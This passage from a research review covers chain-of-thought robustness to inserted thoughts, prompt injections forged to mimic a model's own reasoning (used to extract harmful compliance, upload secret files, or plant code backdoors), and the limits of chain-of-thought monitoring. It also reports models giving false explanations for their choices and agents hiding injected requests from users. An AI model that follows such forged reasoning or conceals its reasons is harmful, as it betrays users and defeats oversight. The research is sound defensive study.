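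In a suitable experiment, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same problems for the same time, but only one copy would have an objective that rewards dependence on steps, such as CSR or LIFT. They would intervene on the steps to confirm that the copies differ in step dependence, and test both on clean problems to see whether they are still equally accurate. They would then add distractors to the questions only and let each copy write its own chain of thought.

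Researchers would need to record whether each chain leaves out the distractor, mentions and rejects it, or builds on it, because a change in u could hide a change in f if they measured only accuracy. People should label at least a sample of the chains by hand, because deciding whether a model used a distractor or only considered it is much like telling bypass from self-correction, which Jia and Mu's automatic judge could not do reliably.

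## Wrong or irrelevant text placed inside the reasoning

Once a distractor enters a model's chain of thought, the model's answer depends on whether it can recover. Researchers test this by writing wrong or irrelevant text into the chain and letting the model continue. This is a form of thought injection, which means placing text in the context so that the model treats it as its own reasoning. Published results range from models losing most of their accuracy to recovering almost completely, sometimes for the same models.

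### Recognising an unhelpful thought and recovering from it

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prepared four kinds of unhelpful thoughts for 2,064 questions in maths, science and programming. Uninformative thoughts are rambling text that doesn't mention the problem. Irrelevant thoughts solve a different question, and misdirecting thoughts solve a slightly altered version of the original question. Incorrect thoughts work on the original question but reach a wrong answer. The main tests used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

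When asked directly, most of the models identified the first three kinds as unhelpful, and the larger ones were almost perfect on irrelevant thoughts. They did much worse on incorrect thoughts, which a model can judge only by checking the working or solving the problem itself.

Yang and colleagues then put the same thoughts at the start of the models' reasoning. Accuracy fell with all four kinds of thought, by up to 92% of its original value. Larger models had no advantage with irrelevant thoughts. When the researchers used only the first 10% of each irrelevant thought, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest. They found a similar pattern in two other model families.

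The gap between recognition and recovery is partly due to the instructions. The recognition prompt specified what to check, for instance whether the thought solved the given question or a different one. In the recovery test, the model had to check this without being prompted to. A general instruction to find and correct mistakes didn't help, changing accuracy by between −5 and +2 points.

Ending the inserted thought with "But wait, let me think again" worked better. It raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, though the models still reached at most about half of their original accuracy. These thoughts continue to a final answer, so the model has to reconsider a question that its reasoning seems to have settled.

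### Seven edits to a model's own chain

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model could solve. They took the models' own chains of thought that had led to correct answers, cut each one at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, edited it, and sampled eight continuations. A model passed on a problem if at least five of the eight were correct.

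Most models passed almost every time with every kind of edit. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early edits did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models still passed more than 99% of the time with five wrong steps inserted at separate points in their reasoning.

Rewording the chain so far, without changing its meaning or adding errors, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Von Recum and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Normally, about 15% of the sentences in a chain expressed doubt, but after the rewording only about 8% of the model's next sentences did. The other edits made the model express more doubt for about five sentences. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy, but their model predated reasoning training and may have expressed doubt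 less often to begin with.

Recovering can take a model much more reasoning, even when its final answer is right. The figures below show the change in chain length, excluding the inserted text. The means and medians are calculated from von Recum and colleagues' results for nine models.

| Edit | Mean change in length | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step by another model | +50% | +6% |
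| Reword all the reasoning so far | +28% | −37% |
| Insert random characters into a step | +86% | +18% |
| Replace a step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +229% | +158% |
| Add a wrong step | +58% | +16% |
| Insert a false mathematical fact | +64% | +20% |
| Replace a step with the start of reasoning on another topic | +96% | +35% |

The means are misleading because one model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much as before even when the added step was correct. A typical model wrote about 16% more when the added step was wrong. It wrote far more when the added text was an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph, although it usually still reached the right answer.

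### Arithmetic errors in a partial solution

Small models did much worse in *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), which tested 13 models on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. Each model received the beginning of a worked solution and had to finish it. The researchers made five kinds of edit, each on 100 problems. The table shows the change in accuracy from the unedited solution, in percentage points.

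| Edit | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a calculation | −18.0 | −58 | −7 |
| Change of units | −8.6 | −33 | −8 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | 0 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 |
| Unnecessary extra steps | −0.4 | −6 | 0 |

Larger models were much better at handling wrong calculations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy from them, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B lost 56 points.

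The tiny loss from extra steps is weak evidence that models can ignore irrelevant text. This edit only added remarks between the steps of the original correct solution, and in some published examples the text already contains the answer. In one, the solution gives Rachel's age as 19 amid comments about her birth year and favourite number, so the model only has to copy it. The losses from unit changes may be overestimated because some questions didn't specify which unit to use, as Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge.

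The models also seem to have treated the text as someone else's work. Several of their answers refer to "the partial solution", and Gemini corrected a typo in it. A request to finish a solution gives a model some reason to rely on what is already written. This may explain why Gemma 3 4B did so badly on easy arithmetic, while the somewhat larger Gemma-2-9B in Jia and Mu's experiments mostly ignored altered numbers in its own chains of thought.

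### Why the results differ

Newer models may account for some of the better results, but they don't explain why Yang and colleagues and von Recum and colleagues got different results, since both tested models distilled from R1 and models from the EXAONE Deep family. The placement of the text is a more likely explanation. Yang and colleagues inserted it before the model had written anything, whereas von Recum and colleagues kept at least roughly the first tenth of the original chain, apart from the edit.

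Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, measured how a distraction's position affected 15 open models. The distraction was the first fifth of the model's own reasoning about a different question, and they inserted it at five points from the start of the chain to 80% of the way through. On problems that all the models normally solved every time, the average recovery rate was 74.9% in maths and 59.1% in programming. Distractions at the very start did the most damage, considerably more than those at the 20% point.

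When Li and Goyal kept the model's first paragraph of reasoning and put the distraction after it, average recovery rose above 83.5% for 13 of the 15 models. This is surprising because that paragraph usually just restates the question, which is already in the prompt. Repeating the question in the chain seems to help the model keep track of what it is supposed to be reasoning about.

The kind of text also matters. A paragraph about slavery is obviously out of place in a problem about two-digit numbers, but the opening of a new line of reasoning, written in the model's usual style, can lead the model to continue it. Von Recum and colleagues found signs of this weakness. When they inserted an unrelated opening early in the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" raised the pass rate by 20.5 points, so the models must have failed at least 20.5% of the time without it. When they inserted a wrong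 step at the same position instead, adding "Wait" raised the pass rate by only about one point.

Problem difficulty probably explains some of the remaining disagreement, since Jia and Mu found that models follow altered steps more often on harder problems. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model could solve, which made recovery easier.

Model size predicts robustness less reliably, because larger models did better with wrong arithmetic but worse with short irrelevant thoughts. In Li and Goyal's maths tests, AM-Thinking-32B had the best normal accuracy (82.6%) but recovered from only 33.4% of distractions, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had 59.9% accuracy and recovered from 98.4%.

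Training seems to cause some of these differences. Li and Goyal trained small models only on correct reasoning from three larger ones, including AM-Thinking-32B. The models that learned from AM-Thinking recovered less often than the others. Further training with reinforcement learning raised their recovery rate by 15 to 29 points. Li and Goyal suggest that copying correct solutions teaches a model what good reasoning looks like, while reinforcement learning also gives it practice at recovering when its reasoning goes wrong.

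The same training improved the models' ability to build on correct reasoning from a stronger model by about 8 points. This counts against a strict trade-off between using good steps and rejecting bad ones, since both improved. But it isn't a direct test of step dependence, because the models also became better at maths in general, and some of the correct reasoning they received already contained the answer.

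### How models recover

Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model answered correctly after a short irrelevant thought. In 16, the model detected that it was working on the wrong question, writing in one case, "The initial question was about number theory, not geometry." In nine others, the chain never returned to the question, but the model solved the problem properly in the response that followed. The other five correct answers were lucky guesses.

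They also read 30 failures. In 28, the model carried on with the irrelevant thought. In 29, the model stopped to reconsider at least once, but it checked only details of the wrong task. Expressions of doubt are therefore a poor measure of recovery by themselves. To recover, the model has to compare its reasoning with the question and go back if they don't match.

Examples from von Recum and colleagues show the same kind of check. After the paragraph about slavery, a model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to the problem. After a false mathematical fact, it went back to the condition in the problem and found the contradiction. After a correct step written by another model, it wrote "Wait", checked the step and accepted it.

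This last case suggests that a model may be able to have both step dependence and robustness, because the same check can lead it to keep a good step and reject a bad one. It is also a reason to be careful with training that may discourage backtracking, such as REMUL.

Models sometimes recover from an error without showing the correction in the reasoning chain. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen et al., 2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 and compared the chain's conclusion with the final answer. In one case, the chain ended with $20, but the model's final answer was $18, which was correct.

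On grade-school problems, three models distilled from R1 reached the right answer despite a wrong reasoning chain in 55–78% of cases and corrected the chain in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the chain more often, in 42.7% of cases, and reached the right answer despite a wrong chain in another 20.1%. On harder maths problems, the first figure rose to 81.9% and the second fell to 10.8%.

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect errors without mentioning them in the text. The models may instead work the problem out again in the response, as in the nine cases described above. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question from the model, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a chain often repeats the facts in the question. The distinction matters for monitoring because new working in the response is visible to a monitor that reads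 the response as well as the chain.

Experiments with inserted errors probably make models look better at correcting themselves than they are. Phan and colleagues' figures imply that when the same four models reached a wrong conclusion on their own in the grade-school problems, the final answer was right only 5–11% of the time. This is partly because researchers insert errors into problems the model can usually solve, while the model tends to make its own errors on problems it can't.

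Models may have internal information about their own errors that they don't express. Yuan, Su and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell correct chains of thought from incorrect ones using the model's activations (*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the text. Yet the models rated their confidence in wrong chains at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 for correct ones.

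Yuan and colleagues could not use this signal to correct the errors. Phan and colleagues had more success with inserted errors. They raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90% by adding a direction to its activations, and lowered accuracy to just over 50% by subtracting that direction.

Open self-correction still seems useful when a model goes wrong without outside interference. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), chains with a detected failure were 39 points more likely to end in a correct answer if they also contained self-correction. This is only a correlation, and some failures may be easier both to notice and to fix.

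A model can correct a bad step without realising that someone else wrote it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the chains from four large open models and asked the models whether each chain had been changed. The models did no better than chance without a warning that edits were possible, and usually only slightly better with one. They often failed to notice that the second half of a chain was missing. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns that models tend to answer yes to such questions, but a model that always answered yes here would have scored only 50%.

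When Napa and colleagues told models that a chain of reasoning contained an irrelevant extra step, the models identified it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, compared with less than 10% for reworded or deleted steps. But when the inserted step was on topic and just didn't follow from the reasoning, they did well below chance at detecting an edit. They also spotted changes in other models' chains about as well as in their own. So models seem to reject inserted text because it doesn't fit the problem, not because they recognise that they didn't write it.

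### Inserted reasons when there is no right answer

That defence is much weaker when the inserted text fits the question and no answer is wrong. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions for which one item almost always appeared in the answer. For the scientists question, that item was Einstein. They then inserted a reason to leave the item out into the model's reasoning. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

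The experiment produced 45,000 lists, a third of them without an inserted reason. Afterwards, the researchers asked the models why they had not mentioned the item.

| Model | Item listed, no inserted reason | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Extreme reason admitted | Plausible reason admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
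| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the lists, but the choice of items is a matter of preference, so the models had no right answer to recover. A list without Einstein is unusual but not incorrect. The insertions also contained instructions, not just reasons. DeepSeek-R1 followed the extreme insertions more often than the plausible ones, perhaps because the extreme ones used "must" and repeated the command to leave the item out, while the plausible ones used only "should".

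The models usually gave another explanation for the omission, such as wanting to cover a wider range of fields. Qwen3-235B was an exception when the reasons were plausible, admitting them 70.9% of the time. The rates may be somewhat too low because Hao and colleagues counted an answer only if it both repeated the reason and presented it as the model's own. They also appear to have asked the question even when the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain.

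Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the real reason. In Qwen3-8B, the false explanations were accompanied by activity in directions associated with sycophancy and, to a lesser extent, in those associated with dishonesty. This is only a correlation, and the model may have produced the kind of explanation that people usually give for such a choice. Either way, the reason was visible in the chain but usually missing from the model's later explanation.

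The location of the text also affected how the model explained its behavior. In a case study, Hao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the same extreme reason to leave Abraham Lincoln out of a list of important presidents, and it left him out wherever they put the text. When the text was in the user's message, the model told the user it had followed their instruction. When the text was in its reasoning, the model called the omission "my own decision" in that reasoning but gave the user an unrelated historical explanation. The system prompt described the model's reasoning as private, which may have discouraged it from mentioning the real reason.

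## Prompt injections written like the model's own reasoning

Inserting text into a model's chain of thought requires control of the software that runs the model, which an outsider usually doesn't have. But an outsider can write a web page or an email that an agent will read, and can make part of it sound like a chain of thought. If the model takes that part for its own reasoning, the effect may be much the same as editing the chain directly. This is a case of role confusion, in which a model misidentifies who wrote a piece of text.

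### Labels and style

Role tags, the labels that mark roles in the context, also indicate how much authority each passage has. A user can give instructions, a web page returned by a tool can supply information but not commands, and the model should act on the conclusions of its own reasoning. An ordinary transformer has no built-in mechanism to enforce these rules, so the model has to learn them in training. A passage's tag and style almost always match there, so the model could learn to recognise reasoning by its style instead of its tag.

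In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye and colleagues tested this with role probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to identify the role the model seems to assign to each token. They trained the probes on passages of web text, putting each passage under five different tags: the developer's instructions, the user, the model's reasoning, its answer and a tool's output. Because the words were the same each time, the probes could learn only what the tags did to the activations. Probes trained on normal conversations could have learned to recognise style instead.

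They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The probes had learned from tags alone, but they responded to the style of the text. With the correct tags, they gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. The probability for the reasoning was 83% without any tags and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's. In the latter case, the probes gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of coming from the user.

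One conversation is weak evidence, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. This time they tagged users' messages as tool output, the same tag that a command hidden in a web page would carry. The probes still put the probability that these messages came from the user at 76–88%, and never put the probability that they came from a tool above 20%. A model might also store the true tag somewhere these probes can't read, so it matters more whether the probe readings match how models behave.

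### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues tested forged reasoning with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models, two open and four closed (o4-mini and three versions of GPT-5). The models complied with 0–4% of the requests sent alone or with standard attacks. With forged reasoning added, compliance averaged 60%. It was above 80% for o4-mini and the two open models, and between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models.

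The researchers also tested agents that had access to a file of secrets while summarising a web page. An ordinary hidden command got the agent to upload the file in 0–2% of attempts, except with gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to 56–70%.

The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd reasons for complying worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when another model reworded the forged reasoning to remove the target's characteristic style while keeping the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. A loss of persuasiveness probably doesn't explain this drop, because if persuasiveness mattered that much, the absurd reasons should have done much worse than the plausible ones.

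The probe readings fit this explanation. The forged text averaged a 79% probability of being the model's own reasoning, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. Rewording the forged text lowered its probability to 29%.

These readings can be taken while the model processes the prompt, before it writes anything, and they predicted which attacks would work. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest readings to 90% in the group with the highest. But the attempts included both original and reworded forgeries, whose success rates already differed greatly, so a similar rise could appear even if the readings didn't predict success within either type.

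In a more convincing second test, Ye and colleagues kept one command fixed and varied the surrounding text in 212 ways, including what it implied about who wrote the command. In 1,000 attempts on agents, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the measured probability that the command came from the user increased. The relationship held even among versions that named the user as the author. The command's wording can't explain this relationship, but something else in the surrounding text could have affected both the measured probability and the success rate.

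### Attacks on agents in 2026

Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) compared injections written in different styles on agents with tools in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*. They asked two large open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2, to summarise a business document that contained a hidden injection. One injected task was to give an outside machine remote access to the agent's computer, exposing secrets stored there. The other was to add a backdoor to a software project and publish the change. Everything ran on an isolated network, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the whole injected task.

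The injected text came in three styles, each with and without tags that marked it as reasoning. The researchers ran each combination 50 times, for 1,200 runs in total, and scored every run by hand.

| Model attacked | Style of injected text | Remote access, tags | Remote access, no tags | Backdoor, tags | Backdoor, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Its own reasoning | 42% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
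| | GLM's reasoning | 20% | 6% | 14% | 2% |
| | A user's request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Its own reasoning | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| | MiniMax's reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| | A user's request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The injection written as a user request failed in all 400 runs, although it asked for the same actions as the others. Injections in the model's own style worked best in three of the four pairings of model and task. In the fourth, the backdoor task on GLM, only one run succeeded, and it used MiniMax's style.

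Style may not fully explain the result because, as Illendula and colleagues acknowledge, the text in the target's style also contained the target's own plan for carrying out the task. A model may more readily continue a plan that it would have produced itself, regardless of the source it attributes the plan to. Separating the effects of style and plan would require testing the same plan in different styles, as Ye and colleagues' rewording test did for harmful requests.

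The tags mattered more here than in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Removing them cut MiniMax's rates by about four-fifths. Illendula and colleagues correctly conclude that stripping tags from incoming text is an unreliable defence, but a filter that stops that many successful attacks is still worth having.

They also ran 6,000 simpler trials in which a user tried to get customer records from a model instructed to protect them. The injected text was short and not tailored to any model. On GLM-5.3-Flash, it worked in 13.4% of trials with tags and 3.8% without. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 13.5% and 9.8%. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, removing the tags made no clear difference (10.6% with tags and 11.8% without).

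About a fifth of the leaks in these trials appeared only in the chain of thought. Illendula and colleagues warn that stripping tags can move leaks into the chain of thought, since such leaks made up a larger share of the total without tags. But for GLM, their number fell from about 19 to 11 per 1,000 trials when tags were stripped, and their share rose only because other leaks fell faster. For Qwen3.8-27B, their number rose from about 18 to 33 per 1,000 trials.

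In the agent experiment, agents nearly always told the user about a hidden request written in a user's voice. When the request was tagged and written in the target model's own style, they didn't mention it in 68–71% of runs on MiniMax and 90–100% on GLM. These figures include failed attacks, and in many of the runs where GLM didn't mention the request, it had ignored it and written the summary. Whether or not the attack succeeded, someone reading only the summary in these runs would not learn that the document contained one.

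### Ordinary injections and reasoning

Reasoning could also protect a model by helping it notice that a document contains instructions. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) tested this with the standard and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B. Each had to recommend one of three applicants for a data science job. Without an injection, both picked the best-qualified applicant, who had a doctorate. Both recommended the least qualified, a supermarket cashier with a business degree, when his CV contained hidden instructions to select him.

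The standard model justified its choice by citing skills the candidate didn't have, which a recruiter could check against the CV. The reasoning model gave a subtler justification, that a native German speaker would fit in best at an office in Mannheim. When the instructions also demanded that his poor grade be presented as a strength, the reasoning model complied, while the standard model left the grade out. But the reasoning model's letter also described one of his weaknesses as "reframed as" a strength, which revealed the manipulation.

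Wirth interprets the subtler argument as unfaithful reasoning. The letter was misleading, but the chain of thought stated the aim openly: "We have to make Jonas look good and the others look bad." A monitor reading it would have had little trouble detecting the manipulation. The study is qualitative and gives no success rates, so it shows that reasoning can fail to stop an injection but not how often it does.

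Anthropic's tests of newer models give some idea of how much reasoning helps. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) includes attack success rates for two other models with reasoning switched on and off. The attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios themselves. The rates below are for the models without Anthropic's injection detectors.

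| Test | Opus 5, reasoning on | Opus 5, off | Sonnet 5, reasoning on | Sonnet 5, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 3.61% | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 84.94% | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Using a computer's screen | 0.18% | 3.57% | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Reasoning lowered the attack success rate in four of the six comparisons, and in Sonnet 5 it halved the number of successful attacks by the stronger coding attacker. This agrees with Zaremba and colleagues' finding that more reasoning often makes attacks less effective. In Opus 5, though, reasoning did not protect against that attacker.

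### Current frontier models

Reported success rates for prompt injections against frontier models range from almost zero to over 90%, depending mainly on the attacker. On a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks, chosen because they worked on several models, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

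These scores can become outdated quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% in July on an earlier version of the benchmark. The September version had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic has also released a newer model, Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content such as web pages. Roughly one indirect attack in 35 therefore succeeded. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, points out that the indirect rate matters more for agents. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so their rates aren't comparable.

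Shade's stronger version is a much harder test because the attacker adapts to the scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of 40 coding scenarios. Injection detectors lowered the share of successful attempts to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test far more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, where the target is unfamiliar and repeated failures may attract attention.

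The result for Fable 5.1 is weak evidence of how well that model itself resists these attacks, because Anthropic's safety classifiers sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks in all 2,826 requests it answered directly, but these may have been easier to resist, since the classifiers had not flagged them.

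Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks, not by tracking where text came from. The contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks supports part of this argument. The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.4% for a single attempt on the fixed benchmark and about 91% against the adaptive attacker. But an attacker with that much practice might also defeat a model that tracked sources well.

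None of these rates separates attacks that imitated reasoning from those that didn't, so they can't show how frontier models would respond to the attacks that worked on MiniMax. Forged reasoning also worked on o4-mini and GPT-5, so the weakness isn't limited to open-weight models. One possible reason is that OpenAI's open and closed models reason in similar styles. But the GPT-5 models were harder to fool than the open ones, and those results are from an older generation of models.

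The success rates generalize less well to other models. MiniMax and GLM responded very differently to the same text, and injections written in MiniMax's style almost never worked on GLM. The attacker in Illendula and colleagues' experiment also had samples of the target's reasoning, which are harder to get when a developer hides the full chain of thought. The 50% success rate is a reason to test closed frontier models for this attack, but it isn't an estimate of how often the attack would work on them.

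### Whether step dependence makes these attacks easier

For forged reasoning to work, the model has to take the text for its own reasoning and then act on it. If the first happens with probability c, and the second follows with probability g, the attack succeeds with a probability of roughly

c × g

Training for step dependence is meant to raise g for the model's real reasoning. If the model can't tell forged reasoning from real, g should rise for the forgery too. Suppose training raises g from 50% to 90%. The success rate would then rise from 30% to 54% if c is 60%, but only from 2.5% to 4.5% if c is 5%. Step dependence is therefore much less dangerous in a model that is good at judging who wrote a text, which is the goal of defences based on authorship.

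Ye and colleagues argue that a model that can't identify its own reasoning could defend itself by distrusting everything that sounds like reasoning, but it would then have to distrust its real chain too, making the chain a less reliable guide to what the model does next. On this view, a model with poor role perception can gain robustness only by giving up some step dependence.

The argument is plausible, but none of these studies varied step dependence and measured the effect on attacks. Models might already almost always follow text that they treat as their own reasoning, so training could raise g very little. The small difference between absurd and plausible reasons suggests this. But models often catch arithmetic errors in their own chain, so they don't always follow it, at least when they can recompute the answer.

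The training method could matter too. CSR alters text where the chain normally goes and penalises the model if its answer doesn't change. A model trained this way might learn to rely on text in that position without becoming more responsive to similar text in a web page. But if Ye and colleagues are right that style matters more than position and tags, the model would probably come to rely on the text in the web page too. Wang and colleagues' mask hides the question while the model writes its answer, so forged reasoning in the question could affect the answer only through the real chain, where a monitor could see it.

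Researchers could settle this with the two models from the proposed distractor experiment, which are copies that differ only in their training for step dependence. In an isolated test environment, they would give both copies the same harmless but unauthorised instruction in three forms: a user's request, reasoning in each copy's own style, and that reasoning reworded plainly.

Role probes, trained separately for each copy, would measure how strongly that copy treated the text as its own reasoning. If the step-dependent copy followed the forged reasoning more often at the same probe reading, but followed the user's request no more often than before, the likely cause would be greater reliance on reasoning. If its probe readings had also risen, the training would also have made it worse at identifying who wrote the text. Fifty runs per condition, the number Illendula and colleagues used, would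 reveal only a large effect. Reliably detecting a rise in success from 10% to 15% would take about 700 runs per copy.

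## What a monitor needs from the reasoning

Step interventions and forged reasoning both test how a model responds to text that someone else wrote. A monitor normally reads text that the model wrote itself, to predict what the model will do or explain why it acted as it did. A model can do well on these tests while its own reasoning is of little use to a monitor, and the reverse can also happen.

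Suppose a model always writes that the triangle's hypotenuse is 13 and always answers 30, but answers 33 if someone changes the 13 to 16. The answer depends on that step, yet a monitor learns nothing about the answer from the chain that it couldn't learn from the question. Now suppose a model will cheat on a coding task regardless of what it writes in its chain, and it writes "Let's hack". Deleting those words might not change the code, but they are what a monitor looks for.

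### Whether every step has to steer the answer

Barez and colleagues set a strict standard for counting a chain of thought as an explanation. The steps must be sound and include all the relevant causes, and the conclusion must depend on them. If we can replace a statement with its opposite and get the same answer, the statement is irrelevant. A model that writes 16 for the hypotenuse and then uses 13 without noting the correction fails this standard, even though its answer is right. They are concerned that people rely on such explanations. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treated the chain as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

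A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, objects to testing faithfulness by inserting errors into the reasoning. It compares the model to a person whose voice an experimenter controls. The person is asked which language is most common in Paris, hears themselves say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and regains control just in time to supply the last word. They can stay consistent by saying "Italian", which is false, or give the true answer, "French", which would count as unfaithful. The post adds that on an easy question, the chain and the answer may both report something the model has already worked out, in which case the chain is accurate even if changing it has no effect on the answer.

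This is a good objection to tests that insert errors into easy problems. It is weaker when the model makes the error itself, because the reader then gets a misleading account that the model wrote without interference. It also doesn't justify leaving a hint that changed the answer out of the reasoning.

Such omissions may have an innocent explanation, though. Most steps serve a purpose, such as storing a result, recalling a fact or checking earlier work. Mentioning a hint usually does none of these, so training that rewards correct answers does little to encourage it. But a monitor misses an unmentioned influence either way.

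Korbak and colleagues set a lower requirement for the chain of thought, since an incomplete one can still reveal misconduct. They say this might happen because the model needs to write its reasoning down to complete a hard task, or because it simply tends to do so. Only the first reason requires the model's behaviour to depend on the text. They list editing tests as one of several possible measures, and also recommend checking directly how often monitors catch misbehaving agents.

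"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" calls monitorability fragile because ordinary development decisions could destroy it. More reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from readable language, grading the chain might make it less honest, and new architectures might reason without text. Step dependence does not prevent the drift, since a model could depend on every step of a chain that nobody else can read.

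### Influences that the chain carries but does not mention

An influence can even pass through the chain without being mentioned in it. In Bürger and colleagues' medical test, the chains almost never mentioned the influence of the patient's sex. To check whether sex acted directly on the answer once the reasoning was done, they took chains the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt, kept the chain fixed, and made the model answer at that point. This produced only about 7% of the full effect.

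Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through the reasoning, perhaps by slightly changing which possibilities the model considered. Making the answer depend more on each step would not, by itself, make this influence more visible.

The monitor must also interpret the reasoning correctly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three OpenAI models judge whether another model had analysed security flaws in code correctly. The judges received the code, the chain of thought, the answer and a reference answer. When judging the main model tested, they chose the right label out of three 42% of the time, less than the 53% they would have scored by always choosing "correct".

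In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. The judges accepted this, although all the functions involved stop at the same null character. A more faithful chain would not have helped them, because they could already see the false claim.

Li and colleagues also describe a monitor that correctly identified, in all 22 cases, whether a supposed expert's opinion had changed a model's answer. The monitor did not need the chain for this, since a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

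### What the chain adds to the prompt

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use four variables to work out how much the chain of thought can add to what a monitor learns from the prompt. X is the prompt, Z the chain, O the output, and Y the property the monitor wants to predict, such as whether the code cheats. The chain depends on the prompt, the output depends on the prompt and chain, and the property depends only on the prompt and output, apart from possible randomness.

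Conditional mutual information is the amount by which the chain reduces uncertainty about the property when the prompt is already known:

I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

H measures uncertainty, and a property equally likely to be present or absent has an uncertainty of one bit. If the information I is zero, even an ideal monitor gains no accuracy from reading the chain. If I is positive, the gain is at most √(2I), with I in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

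The chain's information about the whole output splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first part concerns the property, and the second concerns everything else about the output. A chain is useful to this kind of monitor only if it contains information about the output, but all of that information could be in the second part.

For example, suppose a model's code cheats on its tests half the time and, independently, includes comments half the time. Nothing else about the code varies.

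| What the chain reveals | Information about the output | Information about cheating | Ideal monitor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| Whether the code will have comments | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
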